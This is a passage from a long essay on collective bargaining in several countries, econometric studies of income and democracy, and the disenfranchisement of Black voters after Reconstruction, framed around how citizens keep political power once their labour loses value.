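The latest American figures come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026), and the latest British ones from the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026). Bellmann and colleagues give the German figures except the early coverage estimate, which is for West Germany. Ljunglöf's *Collective agreement coverage and the labour market organisations 2025* gives the latest Swedish figures. Sweden's peak and the French density and coverage figures come from Kjellberg's *Changes in union density in the Nordic countries* (2025). The other figures are rounded historical estimates.

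These numbers are less comparable than they look. The German density figures count only members of the main union confederation, including retired ones. *Unions and Employers' Associations in Germany* (Schnabel 2025) uses a survey of people in work and puts density across all unions at 17.4 per cent in 2021. Britain's higher coverage figure comes from employers and its lower one from employees, some of whom probably don't know that an agreement sets their pay.

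The ratio of covered employees to union members varies far too much between countries for measurement error to explain. France has about ten employees under a collective agreement for every union member, Germany has nearly four, and the United States has little more than one.

### One workplace at a time or a whole industry

Suppose an industry has 100 firms with 100 workers each. If a union has to win recognition at each firm separately and has done so at 30, its agreements cover 30 per cent of the workers. If 20 of those firms then drop the union, or close and are replaced by non-union firms of the same size, coverage falls to 10 per cent.

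Now suppose 60 of the firms belong to an employers' association, which signs one agreement with the union. These firms apply it to all their staff, since paying non-union workers less would encourage them to join the union. Coverage is 60 per cent, and it rises to 100 per cent if the government extends the agreement to the other 40 firms. Union membership could fall from 30 to 10 per cent without changing either figure, as long as the union could still get an agreement signed.

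Coverage is more sensitive to what employers do when an agreement must already cover a minimum share of an industry's employees before it can be extended to the rest. In Finland that share is at least half. In an industry of 100 equal-sized firms, an agreement signed by an employers' association with 60 members would meet the requirement, and extension would bring coverage to 100 per cent. If 15 members left the association, the agreement would no longer qualify for extension, and coverage would fall at once to 45 per cent.

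France has almost complete bargaining coverage despite one of the lowest union densities in Europe, because it extends nearly all its industry agreements. French union membership halved between the mid-1970s and about 1990, so coverage has outlasted that decline by more than thirty years. But extension gives workers less reason to join a union, because the agreement covers them anyway. As Kjellberg notes, French unions risk looking redundant when the state does so much to regulate wages. Extension may be self-undermining, in Greif and Laitin's terms, because it weakens the unions that have to negotiate future agreements.

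Employers have their own reasons to want industry agreements. An agreement usually rules out strikes over its terms while it is in force, and it stops competitors from undercutting each other's wages. Employers' associations also give their members legal advice and help them during strikes. Employers have stayed organized far better than workers have. About 55 per cent of private-sector employees in OECD countries work for a firm that belongs to an employers' association, only four percentage points fewer than in the 1980s.

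Industry-wide bargaining was common in Britain until the 1970s. Conservative governments then repealed the rules that let unions claim an industry's going rate from employers outside the agreement, and many private employers withdrew from industry bargaining. According to the employers' survey, collective agreements now set pay for about 20 per cent of private-sector jobs and 90 per cent of public-sector ones.

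German employers left more gradually. After reunification in 1990, many eastern firms thought western wage rates too expensive, and smaller western firms complained that large companies conceded too much. Employers' associations responded by offering a membership that gives firms advice without binding them to the collective agreement. In 2004, members of Gesamtmetall, the engineering employers' association, employed 57 per cent of western German engineering workers. Gesamtmetall then began to count unbound members, and its share recovered to 68 per cent by the early 2020s. More than half of its member companies are now unbound, so its size is a poor guide to how many workers its agreements protect.

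Many German firms that are not bound by a collective agreement still follow one voluntarily. Their employees and the 49 per cent under formal agreements together make up about three in four employees. But these firms can ignore the next pay rise, so their workers are protected only as long as the employer finds it useful. Even formal coverage often depends on the employer. Bach (2026), in *Zwischen Tarifgeltung, Tarifbindung und Tarifautonomie*, calculates that in 2023 only 11 per cent of German employees were union members working for an employer bound by an agreement, which gives them a direct legal claim to its terms. Another 38 per cent got those terms through a clause in their own contract or a government extension.

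### Sweden's union-run unemployment funds

Sweden has no legal minimum wage, and its government does not extend collective agreements to employers who haven't signed them, so unions have to keep coverage high themselves. They recruit members partly through unemployment insurance funds, most of which are run by unions and subsidized by the state. This arrangement is called the Ghent system, after the Belgian city where it began. Workers can join a fund without joining the union, but many have thought of the two as going together.

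In January 2007 Sweden's centre-right government sharply raised the fees for union-run unemployment funds. Kjellberg's *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007* reports that union density fell from 77 per cent in 2006 to 71 per cent in 2008. The government had weakened the unions without changing their right to bargain. The fees were brought back down in 2014, but the lost members did not return. By 2023 three-quarters of the people in the hotel and restaurant workers' fund did not belong to the union that runs it.

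Collective agreements cover about 90 per cent of private-sector blue-collar workers in Sweden, a share that has hardly changed even though union density among all blue-collar workers fell from 86 per cent in 1993 to 54 per cent in 2025. Coverage has stayed high because most employees work for firms in employers' associations, and unions can press other firms to sign a substitute agreement on the same terms. If a firm refuses, unions in other industries can legally join the dispute. When Tesla refused to sign an agreement for its Swedish mechanics in 2023, dockworkers stopped unloading its cars and postal workers held up its licence plates. Tesla had still not signed two years later, which shows that sympathy action can fail against a rich company determined to resist.

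OnLabor's *Worrying Signs from the World's Most Unionized Country* warns that Swedish bargaining coverage may drop suddenly if union density falls far enough, because employers would have less reason to stay in their associations. It cites Germany as a precedent. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, and stable coverage figures would not show it in advance.

### How American law drifted

Brazil's income test and the Reichstag's districts changed in effect while their wording stayed much the same. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this drift in 2004, when he described American social programmes that had failed to keep up with new risks. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), included drift among the ways in which institutions change gradually without being abolished. People who would gain from an institution's decay can block the upkeep it needs.

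Congress has left the main text of the National Labor Relations Act largely unchanged since 1959, apart from extending it to non-profit hospitals in 1974. To bargain under the Act, a union usually collects signatures from at least 30 per cent of the employees in a workplace, or part of one, and then has to win an election there. The employer must negotiate with a union that wins but doesn't have to agree to anything. Congress amended the Act in 1947 and 1959, partly to ban most of the sympathy action that Swedish unions rely on.

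Jobs moved from factories to services and from the north to southern states where unions were weak. Labour law excludes independent contractors and supervisors, so it protects fewer people when firms reorganize work to use more of them. Unions must keep winning elections at new workplaces just to replace the members they lose when old workplaces close.

Employers have also learned that breaking the law costs them little. The act imposes no fines for dismissing a union supporter. A worker who lost $40,000 in pay before getting the job back, but earned $30,000 elsewhere in the meantime, would receive a basic award of $10,000 plus interest. A firm that expects a union contract to cost it millions may find it cheaper to dismiss union supporters and pay the awards.

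Unions tried to update the law. In 1977 the House passed a bill to speed up union elections and increase penalties, but in 1978 its supporters in the Senate won only 58 of the 60 votes they needed to end a filibuster. Opponents of the unions could block the bill with a minority of senators, which served them nearly as well as passing a new law of their own.

By 2025 only 5.9 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States were union members, compared with 32.9 per cent in the public sector, where other laws apply and employers cannot move abroad. Economic change alone does not explain the private-sector decline. Bargaining in Canada is also mostly workplace by workplace, but union density there has stayed relatively stable, according to the OECD. Some Canadian provinces recognize a union based on signed cards, without an election, and let an arbitrator impose a first contract. Workplace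 bargaining seems to shrink fastest where employers have both the time and the freedom to oppose it.

### Whether the agreements still do the same job

High bargaining coverage may hide a loss of union power. *Trajectories of Neoliberal Transformation* (Lucio Baccaro and Chris Howell, 2017) makes this case for Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, arguing that employers in all five gained more freedom over pay, working time, and hiring and firing. Some governments dismantled the old institutions, while in other countries the institutions survived but began to serve employers' need for flexibility. The surviving institutions resemble elections in a captured democracy, which continue to be held but serve an elite.

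From the 1990s, German unions increasingly accepted opening clauses, which let a firm depart from its industry agreement on pay or hours, often in return for a promise to keep jobs. French reforms in 2016 and 2017 let company agreements override industry ones on many subjects. When the French government raises the minimum wage, the lowest rates in industry agreements often fall below it until unions and employers renegotiate them. A worker on such a rate counts as covered, but the agreed rate adds nothing to the legal minimum.

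Other researchers reply that agreements still affect wages. Bellmann and colleagues report that German firms with agreements generally pay more than firms without them, and that pay varies less between their workers. Firms that voluntarily follow an agreement fall in between. The gap between men's and women's pay is also smaller where agreements apply. These differences would be hard to explain if agreements had no effect, though they may partly arise because firms that already paid well were more willing to keep their agreements. Bellmann and colleagues acknowledge that good causal evidence is scarce.

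Both sides could be right, because comparing firms at one date cannot show a weakening that affected all of them. An agreement may still be worth more than no agreement, but less than it was in 1980. This seems to have happened in Germany, where real pay at the bottom of the scale fell markedly up to 2010 in firms with and without agreements. Rieder and Schnabel (2025), in *Beyond Collective Agreements*, also find that more German firms now pay above the agreed rate. This benefits the workers who get it, but leaves more of their pay to the employer's discretion.

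Works councils have also declined. They represent 37 per cent of employees in German private firms with at least five workers, 13 percentage points less than in 1996, according to Böckler Impuls' *Hartnäckige weiße Flecken* (2025). Existing councils still have considerable legal powers, but a firm has a council only if its employees elect one.

### What kept the protection going

Legal support made protection last longer. French workers stayed covered by collective agreements through decades in which few of them joined a union, while American workers lost coverage almost as fast as they left their unions. But the law held up best where employers or governments also wanted it to. Swedish employers valued industrial peace, and French governments used industry agreements to regulate wages that they would otherwise have had to regulate alone. In Germany, the law let firms leave the agreements,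 and small firms did so because they found them too expensive.

As collective bargaining weakened, voters sometimes won similar protections through legislation. In Germany, pressure for a legal minimum wage grew as collective agreements covered fewer low-paid workers, and parliament introduced one in 2015. Workers did not have to strike for it, but they needed a government that cared about their votes. The law also made their pay depend more on politicians and less on unions.

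Unions had lost members and money, but employers still needed most people's work throughout these decades. Workers whose labour had no value to anyone would have lost much more. The *WSI Industrial Action Report 2025* (Janssen and Dribbusch 2026) counted 261 German disputes with strikes in 2025, many for a country where only about one employee in six belongs to a union. Some of the most effective German unions of recent years have been small ones for train drivers, air traffic staff and hospital doctors, who can halt a service within hours because nobody else is available to do their jobs.

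## Cross-country estimates of the delay between development and democracy

Economists and political scientists have compared nearly every country with usable records, including those whose institutions collapsed within a few years, which case histories tend to leave out. Most of this work is about how a country's income per person relates to its level of democracy.

In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that economic development makes countries more likely to become democracies and to remain so, an idea known as modernization theory. Most rich countries are democracies. If they became democratic because they grew rich, researchers should be able to estimate from their histories how long democracy took to follow. But some economists think income never caused democracy, in which case there is no delay to measure.

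### Comparing a country with its own past

The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but this doesn't show that wealth made it more democratic, because the two countries have differed in many other ways since Europeans colonized them. Researchers try to remove such lasting differences with country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline. In effect, they compare Colombia only with itself at other times to see whether it becomes more democratic as it becomes richer. They add year effects to account for worldwide events, such as the end of the Cold War.

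Suppose one country has an income of $10,000 per person and a democracy score of 0.4 out of 1, and another has $40,000 and a score of 0.9. Over 25 years both double their incomes, and neither score changes. Comparing the two countries would suggest that income and democracy go together, but a fixed-effects estimate, which uses only changes within each country, would find no link because neither score moved as incomes rose.

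Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2004), in *Income and Democracy*, which appeared in its final form in 2008, applied this method to as many as 150 countries between 1960 and 2000. Their basic equation is

d(t) = α d(t−1) + γ y(t−1) + country effect + year effect

where d is a country's democracy score from 0 to 1, y is the logarithm of its income per person, and t−1 is five years before t. The number α measures how much of the old score carries over, and γ measures the effect of income.

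Without fixed effects, γ was 0.072. A country with 10 per cent more income would have a predicted score about 0.007 higher five years later and 0.024 higher in the long run. With fixed effects, γ fell to 0.010, too small to distinguish from zero. The usual margin of error was 0.07 either way, so 0.072 was still just within range. A method better suited to short records ruled it out. Acemoglu and colleagues also looked at changes in income that a country's own politics probably did not cause, such as those from booms among its trading partners, and again found no sign that higher income led to more democracy.

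Acemoglu and colleagues did find a link between income and democracy over the 500 years from 1500 to 2000. They suggest that countries diverged at a few turning points, above all colonization. Settlers in the north-eastern United States created a society of small farmers, which suited both elections and new industries. In Peru and Bolivia, the colonizers built large estates on forced labour, which suited neither. After the researchers allowed for early political institutions, the date of independence and religion, their estimate of the link fell from 0.134 to 0.047. They calculated that, at the lower figure, the average dictatorship of 1500 would have needed an income of $984 billion per person to become fully democratic.

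### Longer records

The critics' main reply was that 1960 to 2000 is an unusual period. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, used data on all sovereign countries from 1820, when hardly any were democracies, and found that income mattered even with fixed effects. He estimates that doubling a country's income has a long-run effect of 0.2 points on the 0-to-1 scale. His coefficients seem to imply about 0.14 instead, if he measured income in natural logarithms as other studies do.

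Acemoglu and colleagues had also tested a longer period, from 1875 to 2000, and found no effect. But they had only 25 countries, with one observation every 25 years. Boix points out that this leaves six observations per country, too few to show much change within each country.

He also argues against a common origin of income and democracy in the distant past. The correlation between countries' incomes in 1850 and in 2000 was 0.78, while the same correlation for democracy was only 0.17. Income explained about 1 per cent of the differences in democracy between countries in 1850 and 47 per cent by 1930. Some countries were therefore already ahead economically when almost none were democratic, and the richer ones became democracies later. Colonial history could still explain this, but only if it shaped economies long before it shaped politics, which would itself be a long delay.

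Boix thinks the link between income and democracy weakened after 1945 partly because the superpowers propped up friendly governments regardless of their countries' incomes. Before the Second World War, at least 86 per cent of countries with incomes above $4,000 were democracies. After it, the proportion reached 80 per cent only at incomes of $10,000 or more. If foreign powers can move the threshold that far, countries don't become democratic at any fixed level of income.

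In *The Democratic Transition*, Murtin and Wacziarg (2011) studied about 70 countries from 1870 to 2000. Income had a significant positive effect on democracy in 24 of their 36 calculations, although these overlapped too heavily to count as separate tests. Doubling income raised a country's democracy score by about a tenth of the full scale. They suggest that Acemoglu and colleagues found no link across the twentieth century because countries that were already democratic in 1900 could not score much higher, however rich they became, and this hid the link among the other countries.

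Primary schooling predicted democracy better than income did. When Murtin and Wacziarg included both, schooling was significant in all eight calculations and income in three. They estimate that going from no schooling to six years of primary school for everyone would raise a country's democracy score by about 0.44 points. Secondary and higher education made no consistent difference. The finding on primary schooling would be mildly encouraging for citizens whose work lost its value, since they could still read, organize and follow the news. Their children's schooling would be less certain if employers no longer needed it.

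Treisman (2011), in *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason*, repeated both sides' tests with the same income figures. Between 1960 and 2000 he found no effect of income, whether he took observations every year or every twenty years. With data going back to 1820, he still found no effect over one or five years, but clear effects over ten and twenty. The disagreement is therefore partly about which period to study and how long to allow for an effect to appear. The longer records make it more likely than not that development promotes democracy, but so slowly that the effect may not show up in forty years of data.

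### Why reform can wait for decades

The clearest figures on this delay come from a later review, Treisman's *Economic Development and Democracy* (2020). He estimated how much more likely an authoritarian country is to cross various thresholds of democracy if its income is ten times higher, for example $10,000 per person instead of $1,000.

| Threshold | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
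|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least minimally competitive elections | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.369 | 0.692 |
| The same, with all men able to vote | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.247 | 0.549 |
| Liberal democracy | 0.014 | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.227 |

In the first row, higher income raises the chance of reform by 1.5 percentage points over one year and by 69 points over twenty. A longer period gives a country more chances to reform, but twenty times the one-year effect is only 30 points, less than half the twenty-year estimate. This suggests that income has an effect over two decades that yearly data fail to capture. However, the one-year estimate is imprecise and could be as high as 4.5 points, which over twenty years would be enough to account for the whole effect.

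Treisman's explanation is that development only makes a country ready for democracy, and something else has to set off the change. In his account, only dictatorship is stable in poor countries and only democracy is stable in very rich ones. At levels of development in between, either can last, depending on whether people expect others to join them in opposing the government. A crisis or a lost war can change those expectations. Argentina moved back and forth between dictatorship and limited democracy from 1912 to 1983, while its income rose from almost $7,000 to nearly $13,000, and it has been democratic ever since.

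The most common trigger is a change of leader. Francisco Franco ruled Spain from 1939 until he died of old age in 1975. Income per person quadrupled and the country industrialized, but it remained a dictatorship. A few years after his death, Spain was among the world's highest-rated democracies. *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman 2014) lists 21 dictators under whom income rose above $6,000. Within ten years of their departure, 16 of the 21 countries had become more democratic. The average gain was 8.1 points on the 21-point scale of the Polity index, a common measure of democracy, compared with 1.1 for all non-democracies.

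Leaders often leave because people are already demanding reform, so cause and effect could be reversed in these cases. Treisman therefore looked separately at rulers who died naturally in office, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with politics. Ten years after such a death, countries with an income of $10,000 had gained 0.19 more on a 0-to-1 democracy scale than countries with an income of $1,000. In decades when the ruler stayed, income made no difference. Recessions and military defeats also had little effect unless they brought down the leader. The estimated effect of defeats that did so is very large, but it rests on only 14 cases.

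New leaders are more likely to reform than long-serving dictators, because dictators who wanted reform have either carried it out or lost power early, and those who remain are mostly skilled at preventing it. Fast economic growth helps them stay in power by pleasing the public and funding the police, even as rising income makes the country readier for democracy. Indonesia's income tripled under Suharto, who looked secure in 1996, but street protests forced him out in 1998 after an economic collapse.

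If Treisman is right, the length of a delay depends partly on when the dictator happens to die or lose power. Suppose two countries with identical economies become ready for democracy in the same year, but one has a healthy dictator of 50 and the other a dying one of 80. The first may wait thirty years and the second only one. Prussia's franchise also ended when its ruler lost power, in the defeat and revolution of 1918.

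The same reasoning may apply when citizens are losing power. Their democracy could be self-undermining, in Greif and Laitin's sense, yet last until a shock exposed its weakness. Democracies replace their leaders every few years, which could provide frequent triggers for change. But an ordinary election follows rules that everyone expects, so it disturbs expectations less than a dictator's death does. Treisman tested the effects of leader change only in countries that were not yet democracies, so his results don't show whether the frequency of elections or their predictability would matter more.

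### How quickly the gap closes

The number α in the equation of Acemoglu and colleagues can be turned into a measure of speed. Imagine that a country's income and other conditions point to a democracy score of 0.8 but that its actual score is 0.3, a gap of 0.5. If 70 per cent of the gap remains after five years, it shrinks to 0.35, and after ten years it is 0.245, just under half the original. If only 40 per cent remains after five years, the gap is already down to 0.2, and it passed the halfway point after about four years. The general formula is

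half-life = years between observations × ln(0.5) / ln(α)

The next table applies it to the published estimates. The half-lives are calculated from those estimates and do not appear in this form in the studies.

| Estimate | Share of the gap remaining | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, no fixed effects | 0.706 after 5 years | 10.0 years |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, with fixed effects | 0.379 after 5 years | 3.6 years |
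| Acemoglu and colleagues, method for short records | 0.489 after 5 years | 4.8 years |
| Treisman, yearly data | 0.92 after 1 year | 8.3 years |
| Treisman, ten-year data | 0.29 after 10 years | 5.6 years |

Treisman's rows come from his 2014 paper and cover only authoritarian countries, from 1820 to 2008.

The first two rows use the same countries and years, but one half-life is almost three times the other. Without fixed effects, the calculation assumes that all countries with the same income are moving toward the same score. A rich country that stays authoritarian for lasting reasons of its own then looks like one that is adjusting very slowly. With fixed effects, each country has its own long-run score, and the half-life measures only how quickly it returns to that score. This second half-life is probably too short, however. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that the method is biased when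 there are few observations per country, and they had about six. The bias makes scores look less persistent than they are, so the true half-life for these data is likely to be between four and ten years.

A half-life of this kind describes an average, and institutions often change all at once, so it doesn't show that citizens who lost their economic importance would lose half their political power within a decade. Suppose 100 dictatorships are ready for democracy, and each has a 6.7 per cent chance every year of becoming fully democratic. After ten years, half of them have changed and the average gap between their institutions and full democracy has halved, but each country is still either a dictatorship or a full democracy. The average wait is about 15 years, and three of the countries are still dictatorships after fifty years.

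The half-life also reflects every departure from a country's expected score, whatever caused it. If soldiers seize power and hand it back four years later, the country's score falls and recovers quickly, which shortens the half-life. But the episode is not evidence about a retention lag, because nobody's economic position has changed. The equation also assumes that scores rise and fall at the same speed, but countries might lose democracy much faster or more slowly than they gain it.

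Even a perfect estimate would not detect a captured democracy, because democracy scores depend mainly on whether elections are free and whether the government faces constraints.

### How long rich democracies last

Studies of how often democracies break down address retention more directly. In 1997, Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found, using data for 1950 to 1990, that the risk of breakdown fell steeply as income rose. A democracy could expect to last about 8 years in countries with incomes below $1,000, 16 years between $1,000 and $2,000, about 33 years between $2,000 and $4,000, and about 100 years between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy fell in any country richer than Argentina in 1975, when its income was $6,055 in 1985 prices.

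Richer democracies had more than 700 years of experience between them without a breakdown. If their true risk of breakdown had been 0.4 per cent a year, the chance of such a record would still have been about one in twenty. An average life of 250 years is therefore just about consistent with the data. Even that figure is optimistic, because the years came from some thirty countries, many of them Cold War allies, and were not independent tests.

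Przeworski and Limongi thought that income kept democracies alive but did not create them. Boix and Stokes (2003) replied that, even in the same data, development made countries more likely both to become democracies and to remain so. Treisman agrees, though again the effect takes time to appear. He estimates that a democracy's chance of still being one twenty years later rises from about zero at an income of $2,000 to 100 per cent at $10,000. These extremes partly reflect his method, which fits a straight line to the data and can produce probabilities above 100 per cent. In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007) dispute both effects. They argue that rich democracies survive because of the same deep historical causes that made them rich, and they found no evidence that income itself protects a democracy.

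Survival counts can also miss breakdowns. According to Boix, 45 of the 53 countries that were democracies in 1960 were democracies thirty years later, and seven of the eight failures were in newly independent states. But this count seems to compare only the first and last years. Chile and Uruguay were both democracies in 1960 and in 1990, but each had more than ten years of military rule in between.

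More recent cases weaken the idea of a safe level of income. The V-Dem project, which rates political systems worldwide, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy from 2018, when its real income was about twice that of Argentina in 1975. An elected government had gradually changed the electoral rules, the courts and the ownership of the media in its own favour, without the army's involvement. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (2025), the political scientists Eli Rau and Susan Stokes found that economic inequality was one of the strongest predictors of this kind of erosion, and that rich and long-established democracies were also at risk if they were very unequal. This matters for a society in which machines do most of the work, because average income could be very high while most people earned almost nothing.

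### Experience and inherited constitutions

Old democracies break down less often than new ones. In 2009 the economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini tried to explain this with "democratic capital", a stock that builds up while a country is democratic and wears away under dictatorship. Democratic neighbours add to it. Using data for about 150 countries over 150 years, they found that countries with more democratic capital were less likely to lose democracy and more likely to regain it.

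Suppose the stock starts at 0 and each year moves 3 per cent of the remaining distance towards 1 under democracy, or towards 0 under dictatorship. It would reach about 0.5 after 23 years of democracy and about 0.95 after a century. Dictatorship would then take 23 years to halve it. Habits of this kind could protect citizens who had lost their economic importance, because people can recognise a fair election without earning a wage. They would also fit Weingast's theory, in which citizens must agree on what counts as an abuse.

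However, the average risk of breakdown can fall as democracies age even if none of them learns from experience. If half of 100 new democracies had a constant 10 per cent risk of collapse each year and the other half a constant 1 per cent risk, the average risk would start at 5.5 per cent. After twenty years, about 6 of the fragile democracies and 41 of the sturdy ones would survive, and the average risk would be about 2.2 per cent. It would have fallen because most of the fragile democracies had collapsed, not because experience had strengthened the survivors. If the sturdy democracies were stable because their citizens were economically important, their age would not protect them once that importance was gone.

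Departing rulers can also write rules that outlast them. Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), found that most new democracies since the Second World War began with a constitution inherited from the dictatorship. These democracies redistributed less income and were less likely to punish former rulers than those that wrote their own constitutions. In Chile, the centre-left won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats in 1989, but Augusto Pinochet's constitution added nine appointed senators, enough to give the right a majority. The appointed seats lasted until 2006.

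Albertus and Menaldo argue that constitutions written by outgoing elites usually change only after those elites have died or weakened, often in an economic crisis. This resembles Treisman's account of why dictatorships end. Their cases show that a group can protect itself well by writing the rules before it gives up office, but most of these elites were still rich enough to defend what they had written. Citizens could likewise put strong protections into a constitution while rulers still needed their work, but they would later have to rely on those protections without comparable wealth.

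### When income and labour part ways

In almost all these data, countries grew richer by employing more skilled and productive workers. Most of the ways Treisman thinks development promotes democracy depend on that work. Factories bring workers together where they can form unions and strike. Governments that want large armies of urban workers may have to offer them political rights. Employers who need skilled staff press for public schools, and in Britain the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 to 100 per cent between 1870 and 1900. Jobs that require independent judgement may encourage people to expect a say in politics too.

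An estimate of the effect of income therefore includes the effect of labour's importance. Suppose that income has no influence on democracy, and that a country's score rises by 0.1 whenever its workers become one step harder to replace. If income also doubles with every such step, a researcher will find that each doubling of income adds 0.1 to the score. If machines then double income twice while workers become four steps easier to replace, the researcher will predict a rise of 0.2, but the score will fall by 0.4. Fixed effects would not have revealed the mistake, because income and labour's importance had moved together within each country as well.

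Acemoglu and colleagues included labour's share of output in one test to allow for inequality, and it did not change their result for income. But that share is an imperfect measure of how much employers need workers, who can be indispensable and still badly paid. It also varied only among economies that could not have run without workers. The most obvious exceptions are the oil states, which have grown rich with little need for most citizens' work. Treisman leaves out the largest producers when he calculates how closely income and democracy have been correlated since 1973.

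## Citizens who kept the vote after losing the power that backed it

Landed elites were small, rich groups, so their history is an uncertain guide to what a broad public could do with little besides its votes. A closer comparison is with large groups that already had the vote when some of the power behind it weakened. The US Army protected Black voters in the American South and then withdrew. Many rich countries stopped needing millions of conscripts. Oil has given some governments an income that doesn't depend on taxpayers, and pensioners vote for decades after they stop working. None of these groups lost everything that made rulers listen to it, and what each kept helps to explain how long its votes continued to influence them.

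### Black voters in the American South

The American Civil War freed more than four million enslaved people. In March 1867, during the postwar remaking of the South known as Reconstruction, Congress required ten of the defeated states to let Black men vote. About 20,000 soldiers initially occupied those states. Well over a thousand Black men won office in the following years.

Black southerners had gained de jure power from outside the South, while the planters, who had owned many of them, still held most of the land. Frieden, Grossman and Lowery (2026) describe in *Was freedom road a dead end?* how the new voters relied on federal force and on the Republican Party, which needed their votes to win in the South. A federal official wrote that wrongs against Black southerners grew "just in proportion to the distance from the United States authorities".

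*Democratization, De Facto Power, and Taxation* (Chacón and Jensen 2019) estimates how much soldiers added to the effect of the Black vote by comparing county taxes. Suppose that after Black men gained the vote, taxes rose by $3 a head in occupied counties with many Black residents and by $1 in occupied counties with few, a gap of $2. If the gap in unoccupied counties was only 50 cents, the soldiers added $1.50 a head to the effect of the vote. In the real counties, those with more Black residents levied higher taxes if the army was there, and their taxes fell further after it left. White supremacists also committed fewer political murders in occupied counties.

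The army might have stationed troops in counties that were already different. Broadstreet's *Sustaining Democracy with Force* describes a related study that avoids part of this problem by using the closure of army posts. The number of posts fell from about 200 in 1871 to 70 in 1876, mostly because Congress had cut the whole army. Counties with troops were more likely to elect Black legislators. That fits Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model, in which an elite makes up for lost legal power with money and violence.

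Taxes were one reason for the violence. Logan found in *Whitelashing* that an extra dollar of county tax per person in 1870 raised the likelihood of a violent attack on a Black politician by more than 25 per cent. Taxes later fell most in the counties where these attacks took place.

The settlement of the disputed 1876 presidential election ended the army's role in southern politics in 1877. The Republicans' interest in Black voters lasted longer. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, but the Senate dropped it early the next year. From 1896 the party won national elections comfortably without the South, so it had much less reason to defend Black voters there.

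Many Black men went on voting after the troops left. J. Morgan Kousser, a historian of southern voting, wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2012) that large proportions of them voted in the next election even in two-thirds of the counties that had seen the worst violence. In *The Shaping of Southern Politics* (1974), he argued that formal laws, such as poll taxes and literacy tests, were instrumental in taking the vote away. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that these laws mostly formalized what violence and fraud had already achieved.

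The draft paper *Disenfranchisement* (Jones, Troesken and Walsh, 2024) offers evidence for a position between the two. It compares turnout in counties with larger and smaller Black populations in ten southern states. Turnout in Mississippi averaged about 75 per cent in 1876, even in counties where well over half the eligible voters were Black. By 1896 the trend across counties implied that almost no Black Mississippians voted. Much of the decline across the South came before the states adopted poll taxes and literacy tests, which usually required an amendment to the state constitution. Democrats could rarely win enough votes for an amendment until they had kept many Black men from voting.

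Southern states reduced Black turnout partly through laws on how to cast a ballot. South Carolina's law of 1882 made voters put a separate ballot for each office into the right box, typically one of eight, and a single mistake disqualified all of a voter's ballots. Other states banned the party symbols and colours that had helped people who couldn't read. Jones and colleagues estimate that ballot laws reduced Black turnout far more than poll taxes and literacy tests did. The size of the effect is less clear, because their conclusion gives 5 to 10 percentage points while their preferred calculations imply about 15 to 24.

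Louisiana's registration figures help to settle the argument between Kousser and Key, at least for one state.

| Date | Black registered voters | White registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 |
| 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| 1 January 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| 1900 | 5,320 | About 125,000 |

The figures up to 1898 come from *The Louisiana Story*, an account by the US Commission on Civil Rights from about 1961. The Black figure for 1900 comes from *James Lee Dickey*, a study of a Black leader in Texas. The white figure for 1900 follows from the commission's statement that Black voters made up 4.1 per cent of the total that year.

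About 94 per cent of the fall in Louisiana's registered Black voters, from 130,000 to 5,000, came before the state's constitution of 1898, after an ordinary law of 1896 had made everyone register again under stricter rules. Kousser was therefore right that a law did more than violence to remove Black voters from the rolls in Louisiana, but that law was the one passed in 1896. The Equal Justice Initiative, an American legal charity, attributes the fall to the better-known constitution.

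The registration law had also removed more than half of the white voters, and the new constitution returned many of them to the rolls. One delegate said the constitution's purpose was to "disfranchise as many Negroes and as few whites as possible". Voters had to pass a literacy test or own taxable property worth $300, unless they, their father or their grandfather had been a voter at the start of 1867, before Louisiana's Black men could vote. Even so, 111 Black men registered under this "grandfather clause" by declaring that their fathers were white voters, according to 64 Parishes, a Louisiana history magazine.

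By 1904 only about 1,000 Black Louisianans were registered. Registration began to recover in the 1940s, but local officials could still require applicants to interpret a passage of the constitution and judge their answers. Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, found that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in the parishes that used this test, with little effect on white registration.

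Black Louisianans stayed on the voter rolls for about twenty years after 1877, if that is when they lost the main support for their vote. Their effective power ended sooner. While they were still on the rolls, officials in the cotton parishes were already reporting huge Democratic majorities from places where most voters were Black. South Carolina passed its ballot law only five years after 1877, but a largely Black district in North Carolina still elected a Black congressman, George Henry White, who served until 1901. The retention lag was therefore roughly 5 to 25 years, depending on the state and on whether a few surviving seats count as power.

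### Why needed workers lost the vote

Southern agriculture depended on Black labour throughout these years. Most Black farm workers on cotton land were sharecroppers, who farmed a plot and owed the landowner much of the crop. Like Chile's inquilinos, they could lose their living for voting against the landowner's wishes, so the landowner's need for workers did not protect individual workers.

Sugar workers were in a stronger position. Frieden and colleagues point out that sugar cane must be cut and processed at the right moment, so a strike could endanger the whole crop. In November 1887, about 10,000 Louisiana sugar workers, most of them Black, went on strike for better pay during the harvest. The governor sent in the militia, and armed white men in the town of Thibodaux killed dozens of Black people. The strike collapsed. The workers' importance to the harvest had given them leverage only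 while they could refuse to work without risking their lives.

Planters even had a reason to take away the workers' votes because they needed their labour, since elected officials could side with workers in disputes over pay and debts. Citizens whose work nobody needed would not face this threat, but they would still face the one Logan found, because owners would have as much reason as before to resist paying taxes to support them.

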